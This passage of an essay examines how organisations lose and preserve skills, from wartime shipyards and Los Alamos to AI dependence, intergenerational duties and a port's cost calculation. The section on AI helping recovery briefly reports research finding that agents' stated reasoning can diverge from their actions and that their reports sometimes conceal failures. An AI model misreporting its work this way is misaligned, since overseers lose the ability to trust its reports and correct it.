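The estimates for the Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in great numbers during the Second World War, vary even more. kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by a writer named Hidalgo, according to which Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month. In the same summary, Peter Thompson later corrected this to between 3 and 6 per cent. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, concludes from records in the National Archives that the loss was much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". Small differences in the monthly rate matter a great deal over ten years:

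| Estimate | Kept each month | Kept after a year | Kept after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 75–85% | 3–14% | Practically nothing |
| Hidalgo's version of Thompson | 94–97% | 48–69% | Under 3% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Thompson, if the loss was zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A manager also needs to know why experience is disappearing, because better pay might keep people from leaving but those who stay would still need practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effect of people leaving from the fading of individual skill, and found that the fading was sizable.

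### From a running factory to a closed one

Even if Benkard's 96 per cent is right for Lockheed in the 1970s, it is not a sound basis for predicting what would survive a ten-year closure. Lockheed finished some L-1011s even in its worst year, so the rate describes a workforce that kept building aircraft while it shrank, grew and changed jobs. There is no reason to expect the same rate in a closed factory.

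Taken literally, the formula greatly overstates how much is lost over long gaps. A plant that closed with 50 aircraft's worth of experience would have 0.37 left after ten years, less than the 1 that Benkard's model assigns to a firm building its first aircraft. But the plant would still have drawings, tools and perhaps a finished aircraft to examine, and these don't fade by 4 per cent a month. The formula would leave about 0.02 per cent of the knowledge of FOGBANK after its 17-year gap, yet the new plant was making usable material about two years after it opened. Similarly, Rocketdyne thought it could restart its F-1 line after two decades for under a fifth of the original development cost.

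The formula's estimates can also be too optimistic. It predicts how many hours an aircraft will take to build, assuming the firm can still build one given enough time. Its smooth curve cannot represent a process that fails completely because one step is missing. The first full-scale batches of new FOGBANK, for example, did not work at all because they lacked one unrecorded impurity.

After a closure, access to skilled workers probably declines quickly, then slowly, then quickly again. Most of the workforce leaves in the first few months. For the next twenty or thirty years, many of them are still alive and could come back or answer questions. Then they die within a few years of one another.

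Planning also affects how well production survives a disruption. Benkard notes in a footnote that Lockheed twice moved production of another aircraft, the P-3 patrol plane. The move in the middle of a production run was disastrous, but the one between runs had minimal effects. A team that restarts also usually builds something slightly different. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, experience with the older versions counted for about 70 per cent as much, and the first of the new planes took roughly a quarter more labour. For a gap of ten years, the record of similar closures is a better guide than any monthly rate.

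### What an AI system rests on

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights. A training program running on thousands of chips adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Making a model from scratch requires chips, data, code and training know-how, and different people understand each of these.

Chips are the hardest to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Much of the skill belongs to the engineers who keep chip plants running. They use it constantly, so for now the bigger danger is that so few plants have people who could teach the work, rather than that those engineers will fall out of practice. Chip-making also needs computers at every stage, so it would be difficult to restart in a world without them even if nobody had invented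 AI.

Training data seems easier to recover, since libraries and public web archives hold enormous amounts of text. Successors could have this text without knowing why a particular mixture of it had worked. Developers choose what to leave out and in what proportions to mix the rest, and they pay people to write and grade examples. Only the teams that made these choices know the reasons, and companies keep many of them secret.

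The basic method of training is public, and students use it to train small models. Training at full scale is hard because chips fail in the middle of a run and a bad setting can waste weeks. Part of the knowledge this requires is relational in Collins's sense, since rivals keep it from one another. Because of this secrecy, several companies in the United States and China have had to learn it for themselves, so the knowledge would survive if one of them failed. But AI may take over some of the work through which people at each company acquire it.

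People already leave much of their coding to AI. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026), Anthropic has reported that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the code for Claude Code, its programming tool. That figure measures output, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's engineers could still do without AI. Most of them presumably learned to program before models could do it for them, just as the first supervisors of the automated plants Bainbridge described had learned the work before it was automated. A lot of the AI-written code may also be routine, and nobody would need to understand all of it to train a model again. People wrote the code for the first capable language models largely by hand only a few years ago, and many of them are in mid-career.

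It is harder to be confident about their successors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often sensible, but a newcomer who only ever reviews this way may not learn why a system is designed as it is. If Ide's model is right, fewer newcomers will also learn from the best people.

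Rohde calls the general problem "capability masking". Managers see plausible output, conclude that they have replaced the skill behind it, and hire fewer people to learn that skill. Rohde supports this with studies in which AI-written code needed a lot of correction, but newer models have made that evidence outdated. The argument doesn't depend on those studies, and may even be stronger when the tool is reliable. The accountants' program was almost never wrong, so their loss of skill became apparent only after it was removed.

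### How AI could help people recover

Successors may not need to rebuild AI if the old models still exist. Unlike a person's skill, which fades and dies with them, a file of weights does not change, so anyone with an intact copy and a suitable machine could run a model ten years later and get the same abilities. The program that runs it can be less than a thousand lines long. Developers have published the weights of many strong models, so copies exist on private computers in many countries, and it would be very hard to lose them all. A society that had forgotten how to train models but still had these copies would have AI, though it would gradually become dated. The models would not know about new laws or discoveries, although users could give them documents to read.

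AI can also help to preserve know-how while experts are still working. In Cho and colleagues' experiment with maths tutors, a model described the experts' methods more usefully than the experts did. A learner can also question a model, but not Rocketdyne's taped interviews. AI agents leave more of a record than a welder does, because their instructions, plans, failed attempts and test results are already text. A laboratory that keeps all of it may pass on a fuller record than any factory ever has. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents' stated reasoning does not always match what drove their actions, and that their reports sometimes conceal failures, so the laboratory should not take the record entirely at face value.

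Models might also help recover facts that people have lost, if something survives to test their guesses against. The accountants had to work backwards from old spreadsheets and client records to find out how their program had done its calculations. A model could try many formulas on the same records and keep only those that reproduced the old figures. Testing each guess about FOGBANK would have meant making another batch, and for a manual skill there may be nothing left to test a guess against.

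Training know-how falls in between, because a proposed method can be tested but each test takes a lot of computing. A written record of what worked could therefore save even a very capable AI from running many of these tests.

### When the help fails too

A sextant is a good backup for satellite navigation because a satellite fault cannot affect it. Many of the ways AI could help people recover from losing it can fail along with the AI.

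Stored weights are useless without hardware to run them. Small models run on ordinary laptops and phones, so only a general loss of computing would make them unusable, but the largest models need racks of specialised chips that wear out. If the chip plants stopped, owners could keep some machines running for a time with parts from others. The best use of those remaining years might be to use the models to teach people how to make chips, and to print the lessons.

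A loss of access is much more likely. Most people who rely on AI use a company's servers over the internet and have no copy of the weights. The company might fail or change its terms, or a government might order it to cut them off. An organisation can protect itself by keeping a published model on its own machines, but it also needs copies of its instructions and past work. The accountants could reconstruct the old calculations only because their client records were still readable after the firm stopped using the program.

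Distrust is a harder case. If people stopped using a working model because they believed it had deceived them or contained a hidden fault, every backup would have the same suspected defect. A model from another company might help, unless it had been trained on the suspect model's output. People could still accept answers they can check, such as a formula that reproduces old figures. But learners would lack much of the skill needed to check a lesson on reading scans or training a trustworthy model. The archives may also be suspect. Frimpong warns that an AI system's judgements remain in an organisation's records after the system is gone, and that later staff can mistake them for established facts.

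### A short outage, a ten-year halt and a permanent loss

During an outage of a few hours or days, people don't need to rebuild AI, but they have no time to relearn skills and must rely on those they already have. In many jobs this would cause little harm. The support agents whose assistant broke down still worked faster than they had before they got it, and an accountant can postpone a depreciation report until next week. The danger is in work that can't be postponed or safely stopped. A single failure at a large provider would also affect many organisations at once, so a hospital could not count on borrowing staff or systems from a neighbouring one. A model on a local machine would help during a provider failure, but not during a power cut.

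A law, a general loss of trust, or a war that cut off the supply of chips might halt AI for ten years. The first year or two would be the worst for people who had to work unaided. By then they would have had about as long to recover as the accountants needed, and most professions would still include people who had practised before AI. Those veterans would have to teach everyone who had never learned, while also doing the work that AI used to do. How well this went would depend heavily on when the halt came, because plenty of veterans would still be working in 2030 but hardly any in 2060.

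The prospects for restarting AI after a ten-year halt look fairly good. A researcher who was 35 when the halt began would be 45 when it ended. The papers, the code and probably the weights would survive, and everyone would know that AI was possible. If the halt applied only to training new models, the chip plants would probably stay open, since phones, cars and ordinary computers need chips too. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that civilian nuclear power helps preserve bomb-making skills in much the same way. The FOGBANK and F-1 cases suggest that a restart would take a few years and cost much less than starting from scratch. This evidence is weak, because FOGBANK was a single material and the F-1 figure was an estimate for a restart that never took place. If the chip plants had also closed and their staff had scattered, rebuilding would be a far larger job than in either case.

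AI seems unlikely to be lost for good. Every copy of the weights and the means of making chips would have to be lost, and every attempt to start again would have to fail for perhaps two generations. Only a catastrophe that destroyed much of industry seems likely to cause all of this, and the survivors would need food, clean water and medicine long before they needed a language model. People could also choose to give up AI permanently, but then they would not want to rebuild it.

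If successors never rebuilt AI, they would have to work without it permanently, but they would have as long as they needed to learn how. People invented nearly all of today's unaided skills without AI and could presumably do so again, though those who lived through the gap would suffer great hardship. Successors would have more trouble recovering knowledge that AI had worked out and no person had ever understood, such as why a program that runs a power grid contains a particular line. If the explanation had existed only in the lost system, someone would have to rediscover it or replace the program with one people could understand.

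## Choosing which skills to keep for later generations

People don't miss most of the skills they have abandoned. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the example of finding longitude, which was once a great scientific problem. Now anyone with a satellite receiver can do it without expertise. Keeping a skill takes money and people's time, so anyone who wants to keep one for later generations needs a reason.

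### What one generation owes the next

The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss set out a theory of what we owe our successors in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Her *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations* applies this theory to rivers and groundwater. Brown Weiss treats each generation as a trustee, which may use what it inherits but must look after it for those who come next. To find fair terms, she asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would live early or late in history. She thinks they would want every generation to leave the planet no worse than it found it.

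She derives three duties from this. Conserving options means keeping resources diverse enough for successors to solve their own problems. Conserving quality means balancing damage in one place with improvement in another. Conserving access means successors should not have to pay an extraordinarily high price for something essential because their predecessors ignored the cost of using it up. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) summarises the duty to conserve options as covering both cultural and natural resources, so it is reasonable to apply that duty to skills.

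Brown Weiss would preserve only the kinds of diversity that make a system robust, which may be far less than all of it. But she also gives the example of helium, which people wasted by burning off natural gas from deposits that contained it before anyone recognised its value. The problem is that someone could use this example to defend keeping any skill at all.

By contrast, the economist Robert Solow argued in *Sustainability*, a 1991 lecture, that we owe later generations the capacity to live as well as we do rather than any particular thing, because we do not know what they will want or what technology they will have. A generation may therefore use up a resource if it leaves something at least as useful in its place. On this view, losing a skill does not wrong later generations if they get something better.

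Solow's and Brown Weiss's positions are closer than they sound. Brown Weiss counts desalination technology among the options worth keeping, and says that a generation that empties an aquifer may owe its successors research into alternatives. Solow's rule is satisfied only if the replacement is still available when successors need it. The two differ mainly over who has to make the case. Solow would ask the person who wants to keep a skill to show that successors would be worse off without it. Brown Weiss would put that burden on whoever is giving the skill up, who would have to show what options remain.

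### Whether AI can take a skill's place

For everyday work, a good AI system may be a better choice than the skill it replaces. But a fallback has to work when the AI does not, so the AI cannot be its own fallback. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) makes a similar point about flying an aeroplane by hand, a skill that is not out of date but stays hidden until a pilot needs it. An organisation can still satisfy Solow without keeping the skill, provided it has something else that would survive the AI's failure. That might be a second supplier or a plant that shuts itself down safely.

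It also matters whether people could reverse the exchange. Brown Weiss describes polluted groundwater that engineers could clean in principle, but the cost is so high that the damage is effectively permanent. The loss of a skill can be effectively permanent too, if rebuilding it would take longer than people could wait.

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, the mathematician Tim Gowers imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but he thinks reviving the subject would take decades because nobody would know what to do with them. He fears that AI could have the same result more slowly, if people stop putting in the years it takes to become an expert. His estimate of decades is an informed guess. The comparison works best for a society that has lost both its experts and its AI, since survivors who still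 had AI could ask it to teach them.

A rule that required later generations to consent to what they inherit would forbid both keeping a skill and dropping it. They cannot consent to inheriting a dependence, and a child whose school makes him spend years on an obsolete skill has not agreed to that either. People also inherit their language, roads and national debt without consenting to them. People now can leave their successors a practical way to end the dependence, which is close to what Brown Weiss means by access.

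Belshaw adopts the labour theorist Harry Braverman's idea that what matters about deskilling is who decides on it. He defines "unlearning" as choosing to give up a skill that no longer has value to the person who has it. Someone who never learned the skill had no such choice, and may not be able to judge whether an AI is doing the job well. This is a reason to keep some practitioners who can advise everyone else, but not a reason to make everyone learn the skill.

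### The case for letting skills go

People alive now bear the burden of preserving skills for later generations. *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intergenerational Equity in Global Environmental Governance* lists limited altruism towards the future and ignorance of what later people will prefer among the standard objections to theories like Brown Weiss's. Brown Weiss partly accepts the first objection, since one of her criteria is that the present generation should not have to make great sacrifices.

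Keeping a skill in practice may harm people who have no say in the decision. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in about three more patients in every hundred than they did without it in the same months. If the tool caused that difference, a clinic that switched it off to keep its doctors in practice would miss those adenomas. Training on simulated cases would avoid this, but someone would still have to pay for the doctors' time.

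Preserving manual skills can also keep people from adopting better tools. A hospital that insisted on being able to do everything by hand would have to reject any treatment too fast or too intricate for a human to perform. Under the same rule, airlines would have had to reject some of the automation that helped make flying safer.

Later generations may also not want the skill. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, recalls how students in the 1980s would go to a library shelf for one book and find a more interesting one beside it. Libraries worried that online searching would end this, and for a time they offered a "look around" feature on their websites. Gans has never used the feature, so the libraries were trying to preserve something that at least one reader no longer wanted. This does not prove that the habit was worthless, because a reader who has never browsed a shelf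 does not know what he is missing.

These objections are strongest against making a whole profession keep practising a skill, and much weaker against paying a few people to maintain one that would be slow to rebuild.

### Whether understanding has a value of its own

These arguments all base a skill's value on what it produces. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a different argument. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that their statement came a week after AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems. Tao (2026), a signatory, published the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and more than 7,000 others added their names within days.

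The medallists say that the aim of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a sign of it. The solution to a famous problem usually contained new ideas, which others would discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. Senior mathematicians also set problems mainly to develop their students' skill. If AI supplies the answers directly, the answers no longer show that anyone has understood more, and the medallists fear losing the "human transmission chain" by which mathematicians pass on ideas.

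Gowers agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn from struggling with a problem. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began by listing the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences eventually gives a constant for any whole-number power. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he later studied it at school.

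However, Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, denies that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. He says that some, including him, mostly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end. He also said in his earlier post that the pleasure of working slowly is a weak reason to resist AI, because so few people enjoy working that way.

Nguyen goes further and calls understanding partly a luxury, since mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand. In the other reply on Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan points out that universities rewarded researchers for the number of papers they published long before AI became good at producing papers. He also asks why an AI that is excellent at proofs should be poor at understanding.

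Doğan's question is a good one, but a model's understanding does not help people who do not bother to learn from it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a young researcher who uses AI in his work, fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them.

Others expect mathematics to survive if its institutions change. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, says that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connected with number theory, would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. He would rather change how mathematicians hire, publish and train students than try to influence AI companies. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would give less weight to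 published papers and more to talks, discussion and oral examinations, where people have to show what they understand.

If understanding is valuable in itself, it is an exception to Solow's rule, because no amount of AI output can make up for losing it. That is a reason to support mathematicians as many countries support orchestras. Few skills qualify for this exception, though. Hardly anyone would say that humanity is poorer when an accountant forgets how to track depreciation differences. The argument also does not require people to work unaided, since a mathematician who learns a proof from AI still gains the understanding. A pilot, by contrast, may learn exactly how an autopilot works and still be unable to land without it.

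### Working out what upkeep is worth

For most skills, then, the choice depends on consequences. Someone deciding whether to keep one needs answers to five questions:

1. How much harm would follow if people needed the skill and did not have it?
2. How likely is it that they will need it in a given year?
3. How long would it take to rebuild?
4. What would it cost each year to keep?
5. Who would pay, and who would benefit?

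A hypothetical port uses AI to plan how cranes load its ships. Each year it has a 1 per cent chance of having to give up the AI, perhaps because the supplier closes. Without anyone who can plan by hand, the port and its customers would lose $100 million a year for the five years it would take to train new planners, or $500 million in all. The average loss is therefore 1 per cent of $500 million, or $5 million, a year. If a team of human planners would prevent the whole loss, keeping them is worth up to $5 million a year.

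This figure already includes the time needed to rebuild the skill. If the port could train planners in two years instead of five, the loss would be $200 million and upkeep would be worth at most $2 million a year.

The ceiling also depends on whether upkeep works. A team that has practised too little might prevent only half the loss, and would then be worth no more than $2.5 million a year. The probability makes an even bigger difference:

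| Yearly chance of need | Most worth paying if upkeep prevents the whole loss | Most worth paying if it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| 1% | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 5% | $25 million | $12.5 million |

Nobody is likely to know the yearly chance of needing the team, because AI suppliers have a short history. It is often easier to calculate how high that chance must be to justify the team's cost. If the team costs $2 million a year and would prevent the whole loss, it pays for itself when the chance is above 0.4 per cent, or once in 250 years. If it would prevent only half the loss, the chance has to be above 0.8 per cent. The managers then only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

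If they can't agree, they can average their estimates. Suppose half of them put the chance at 0.1 per cent and half at 5 per cent. If the port gives both views equal weight, the average is 2.55 per cent, which makes full protection worth $12.75 million a year. Almost all of that comes from the higher estimate, so it is worth checking the reasons for it carefully.

A long quiet period should lower the estimate, but less than people tend to assume. The port would have about a 21 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without trouble if the yearly risk were 5 per cent, and a 97 per cent chance if it were 0.1 per cent. After 30 quiet years, it should therefore put about 18 per cent weight on the pessimists' figure instead of 50. The average falls to about 1 per cent and the ceiling to $4.9 million, a large reduction but still well above zero. This assumes that the risk has stayed the same,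 although the port might have moved to a less reliable supplier in the meantime.

The port's best option may be to spend less than the ceiling. Suppose it could spend $4 million a year to prevent the whole loss or $1 million a year to prevent half of it. At a 1 per cent chance of the loss, the cheaper plan has an expected net benefit of $1.5 million a year, compared with $1 million for the more expensive one. The port should also compare both plans with protection that doesn't rely on human skill, such as a contract with a second AI supplier.

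### Who pays

The port may refuse to pay even when upkeep is clearly worthwhile. If shipping companies would bear $400 million of the loss, the port has only $100 million at stake and would rationally spend no more than $1 million a year. A regulator could require the port to keep the team, or the shipping companies could help pay for it through their fees.

Collecting money from people who are not yet born is harder. Brown Weiss suggests using bonds to spread the cost of cleaning up old pollution over several generations, and appointing an ombudsman to speak for people who cannot yet take part in decisions. Borrowing makes more sense for a training centre that will last for decades than for this year's practice, because the benefit of the practice will fade long before the lenders are repaid.

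Accountants also usually discount future benefits, which makes distant ones look small. At 3 per cent a year, $5 million of protection in 30 years is worth about $2.1 million today. Brown Weiss thinks discount rates do not represent later generations well enough. A port deciding whether to train planners who will be needed in 2056 should at least check how a lower rate changes its answer.

### A published scoring scheme

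Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a more formal way to decide. They work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, though their scheme is not the bank's official policy. The scheme first requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. An analyst then fills in a form about the job, which produces scores from 0 to 1 for four risks: loss of tacit knowledge, loss of resilience, trouble with regulators and loss of trust. A job stays with people if it scores 0.70 or more for loss of tacit knowledge or loss of resilience. High scores for the other two risks lead to a mix of human and AI work.

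The tacit knowledge score is

0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how much of the job's judgement someone could write down. Irreversibility depends on how much experience and training the job requires and on whether only a few people have the knowledge. Criticality depends on how much damage a mistake would do and how many other tasks rely on the job. In the examples, entering invoices scores 0 and can go to AI, while senior architects' reviews of major design decisions score 0.80 and stay with people.

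The weights have no empirical basis yet, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say the laboratory's own experts agreed on them in early 2026. They also describe 0.70 as the point beyond which organisations have historically been unable to repair the damage, but they cite only two general books on tacit and organisational knowledge to support this. Their examples are simplified profiles, and a study of past automation decisions has not yet produced results.

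They found that the threshold could rise by at least 14 per cent before the outcomes changed. This shows that their examples are not borderline cases, but not that 0.70 is the right threshold. The results can be much more sensitive to the scheme's assumption that the risk to tacit knowledge grows by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. Nobody has measured how fast the risk actually grows. At 0.03 a year, a job they score at 0.56 today would reach 0.71 in five years and cross the threshold, but at 0.02 a year it would reach only 0.66.

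One part of the resilience score seems backwards. A job gets a lower risk score if the person doing it detects new kinds of threat, which makes the job easier to hand over to AI. Losing that person ought to be a reason for more caution. Answering "yes" to whether the person detects new threats lowers the score by about 0.17, so a job that scored 0.82 with "no" would score about 0.65 and pass.

The scheme also triggers a warning when AI does at least 80 per cent of a process, measured by time, but cancels it if the law requires a human to take part in any step. In one example, a bank automates four of the five steps in making a loan, and a person supervises the fifth. That person might not know how to do the other four.

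More seriously, the scheme ignores how likely people are to need the skill and what it would cost to keep. Two jobs with the same answers get the same result even if one fallback is needed every month and the other once a century. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues defend their caution by saying that an organisation can reverse a decision to keep people but not the harm from letting them go. That is a fair reason for the port to pay slightly more than its ceiling while it learns how reliable its supplier is. But the same argument would apply every year, so the port should decide in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop paying extra.

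The form is more useful than the score because its questions about training time, exceptions, documentation and how many people have the knowledge would help the port estimate how long it would take to replace its planners. The port could use that estimate in its own calculation and ignore the score of 0.70.

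## Keeping a skill alive and testing that it survives

If the port decides that human planners are worth $2 million a year, it still has to choose how to spend the money. Listed roughly from weakest to strongest, it could record interviews with its present planners, build a simulator, switch the AI off every Friday, reserve jobs for trainees, or have people plan some ships by hand all year. The stronger methods usually cost more.

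### Archives and recorded interviews

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted the spring issue of its magazine to how it preserves knowledge. The lab has good reason to worry about losing that knowledge, since more than half its staff have worked there for less than five years. Over eight years, a team has recorded more than 100 videos of experts explaining their methods and decisions, often shortly before they retire. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says that scientists in the testing years were too busy to write things down, and that knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone."

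An archive preserves explicit knowledge and any reasons an interviewer thinks to ask about, and it is fairly cheap. The laboratory's research library holds tens of millions of items and has a staff of about 60.

Archives can fail because their materials decay. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) describes 68 reels of early nuclear test film on nitrate stock, which burns easily and eventually crumbles to powder. Archivists saved 65 after buying special safes and a new scanner. The other three, which held original footage of the 1945 and 1946 tests, had decayed too far, and the laboratory blew them up on its explosives range.

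A document can also survive without anyone being able to find it. Los Alamos staff calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of weapons papers, so they now use AI to index them. Researchers can search more than two million of the papers through a chatbot, which returns documents instead of writing its own answer. This makes the archive far more useful, but anyone keeping it as a fallback in case AI is lost also needs a catalogue that works without AI.

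It is harder to know whether the records are good enough to work from. Rocketdyne never tested its taped interviews, because it never resumed production of the engine. Los Alamos, however, is making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and its staff consult the detailed production records of the closed Rocky Flats plant as they work. The head of the division that keeps the records says they lead to better decisions, but he doesn't say what the pit makers had to work out for themselves.

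### Simulators

Los Alamos is the only place in the United States that makes plutonium pits, so it cannot hire people who already know how to make them. The workers handle plutonium through long, heavy gloves fixed to the wall of a sealed box. Since 2020, a training academy has prepared nearly 1,000 people for this kind of work, partly in a mock laboratory with no radioactive material.

Jill Gibson, a writer for the magazine, tried the mock laboratory. When she reached for a roll of tape with finger and thumb, her trainer showed her how to grip it with the whole hand to avoid straining a muscle. The trainer had spent 19 years working in gloveboxes. Each trainer teaches three people at a time and assesses them one by one. Those who pass go on to a mentor in the real plant and must requalify every two years.

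A simulator preserves movements and set procedures, and it lets beginners make mistakes that would be dangerous in the real plant. It requires equipment and the time of trainers who could be doing the job themselves. Its main weakness, as Bainbridge noted, is in training people for faults that nobody has foreseen. It can also become less realistic without anyone noticing. Gibson's trainer would know if the gloves felt wrong, but a successor who had learned only in the mock laboratory might not.

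### Practice without the automation

A navigator with no satellite signal can find a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant and calculating from tables. The US Naval Academy taught this for more than a century. Military Times (2015) reports that the academy dropped the required course in 1998, after a review committee judged it outdated. The satellite Global Positioning System (GPS) was accurate to within feet, while a skilled star navigator might get within 1.5 miles.

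Some lessons in celestial navigation continued for a few years. According to the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Naval Academy removed the subject in 2006, the same year the Navy stopped teaching it in the fleet. The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy resumed teaching the subject in the summer of 2015.

News reports gave the threat of cyberattack as the reason. Arneson says cyberattack is not the most likely way to lose GPS, and mentions electrical failures, satellite faults and worn equipment. The threat was not new. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* mentions a surprise military exercise that exposed serious cyber weaknesses in 1997, a year before the Academy dropped its course.

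The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation because another academy had never stopped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the US Merchant Marine Academy had taught it throughout, and one of its instructors shared his materials. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants.

Another safeguard had already failed by then. In the early 1980s Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, set up a foundation to keep in touch with people who could teach star navigation in an emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," he said. A register of experts lasts only as long as they do unless a school keeps training new ones.

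The Naval Academy restored much less celestial navigation training than it had dropped. In the 1990s, students took sights with a sextant and did calculations that could involve 20 figures for each star. The new teaching consisted of three hours of theory, with slides, homework and tests, and Military Times says it would not make anyone skilled with a sextant. The Academy's offshore sailing team probably preserves more of the skill, because in a race to Bermuda its members stop using GPS once they are 50 miles out and navigate by the stars.

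Regular practice of this kind preserves the ability to do the job and to keep track of what is happening, which the airline pilots in Casner's study had partly lost. It takes working hours, and the work may be worse while the tool is off. It fails when it is too rare or too easy. One of the Academy's instructors studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before joining a cruiser, and never needed a sextant aboard. The aviation rules have a similar gap, since they require yearly checks but little hand flying in between.

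Teaching is also much easier to resume after a short break. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Coast Guard Academy stopped teaching star navigation for only three years, from 2005 to 2008. After three years, most of a subject's former teachers are probably still working.

### Places for trainees

Successors have to learn a skill before practice can maintain it. David Moir, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 54 years, feared that the laboratory would run short of people who understood its particle accelerators, because American graduate schools had less money and were taking fewer physics students. He persuaded his group to create jobs for recent bachelor's graduates, and it hired three in the first year and four in the second.

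The recruits spend about six months beside the operators of a machine that takes X-rays of mock weapon parts as they explode. They learn to run it, trace faults and press the button that fires the experiment. Then they research questions the group's physicists want answered. They have real work to do, which Beane's trainee surgeons mostly lacked.

A protected training position keeps trainees working beside experts. It requires a salary and a good deal of an expert's time, and Moir's group leader hesitated before agreeing to one. Where AI could do the trainee's share of the work more cheaply, the employer has to deliberately reserve that work for the trainee.

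These places need protecting for years. A Los Alamos physicist says that weapons designers take five to ten years to become really productive. The laboratory's advanced course for them lasts three years, takes 10 to 15 students and occupies them for up to 20 hours a week. An employer that cuts such places in a bad year may not notice the effect until the experts retire. Trainees may also leave. One of Moir's has already gone to graduate school, and the laboratory can only hope he comes back.

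### Never stopping for long

The strongest way to preserve a skill is to keep making what it produces. At Ise, the most important Shinto shrine in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main halls every twenty years on an empty plot beside the old ones. They completed the 62nd rebuilding in 2013, and the next is due in 2033. A carpenter who helps with one rebuilding at 25 can help lead the next at 45 and advise on a third at 65. Beginners work alongside experienced colleagues and have the old halls next door to copy.

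Rebuilding the Ise shrine preserves the whole chain of work, from choosing the timber to fitting the last joint. The 2013 rebuilding cost more than 50 billion yen (roughly half a billion dollars), which also paid for remaking some 1,500 garments, weapons and other treasures. The practice can also fail, as it did when civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The shrine recovered, probably because carpenters elsewhere in Japan were still building in wood, though the new halls may not have matched the old ones exactly.

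British submarines show what can happen when production nearly stops. Britain builds its nuclear submarines at a single yard in Barrow-in-Furness, where workers laid the last keel of the Vanguard class in February 1993 and the first keel of the next class, Astute, in January 2001. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the British Ministry of Defence by the American research institute RAND, reports that by 2009 the first Astute was 57 months late and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over its original price.

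Lost skill was part of the trouble. The yard's workforce had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many suppliers had left the business. The yard had kept building surface ships, which are much simpler than submarines. It had not tested a new nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for about 17. RAND partly blames lost knowledge for the mishaps that followed the launch. The clearest evidence of the loss is that the ministry had to ask for help, and in 2003 about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, began working on the project. They helped set up the design software and taught the yard newer building methods, and one of their colleagues eventually took charge of the project at Barrow.

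But much else went wrong. The ministry made a company that had never designed a submarine responsible for the design, and that company put its design team in Farnborough, at the other end of England from the yard. The ministry also cut its own staff at the yard from about 50 to four. The contract paid for pipe and cable by the amount installed, so workers installed them before the design was ready and later had to rip them out. In 2007 the ministry added £580 million to the price because of inflation and mistaken assumptions about the yard's schedule.

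RAND does not divide the £1.35 billion overrun among these causes, so we cannot tell how much of it was due to lost skills. The causes also overlap, since a ministry with more of its own submarine experts might have seen what was wrong with the contract.

An earlier RAND study, done while the first Astute was under construction, estimated that Britain needed about 200 designers and engineers working continuously on submarines to keep its design skills. If each cost, say, £100,000 a year, employing them for the eight years between the laying of the two keels would have cost £160 million. Preventing about an eighth of the overrun would have covered that cost.

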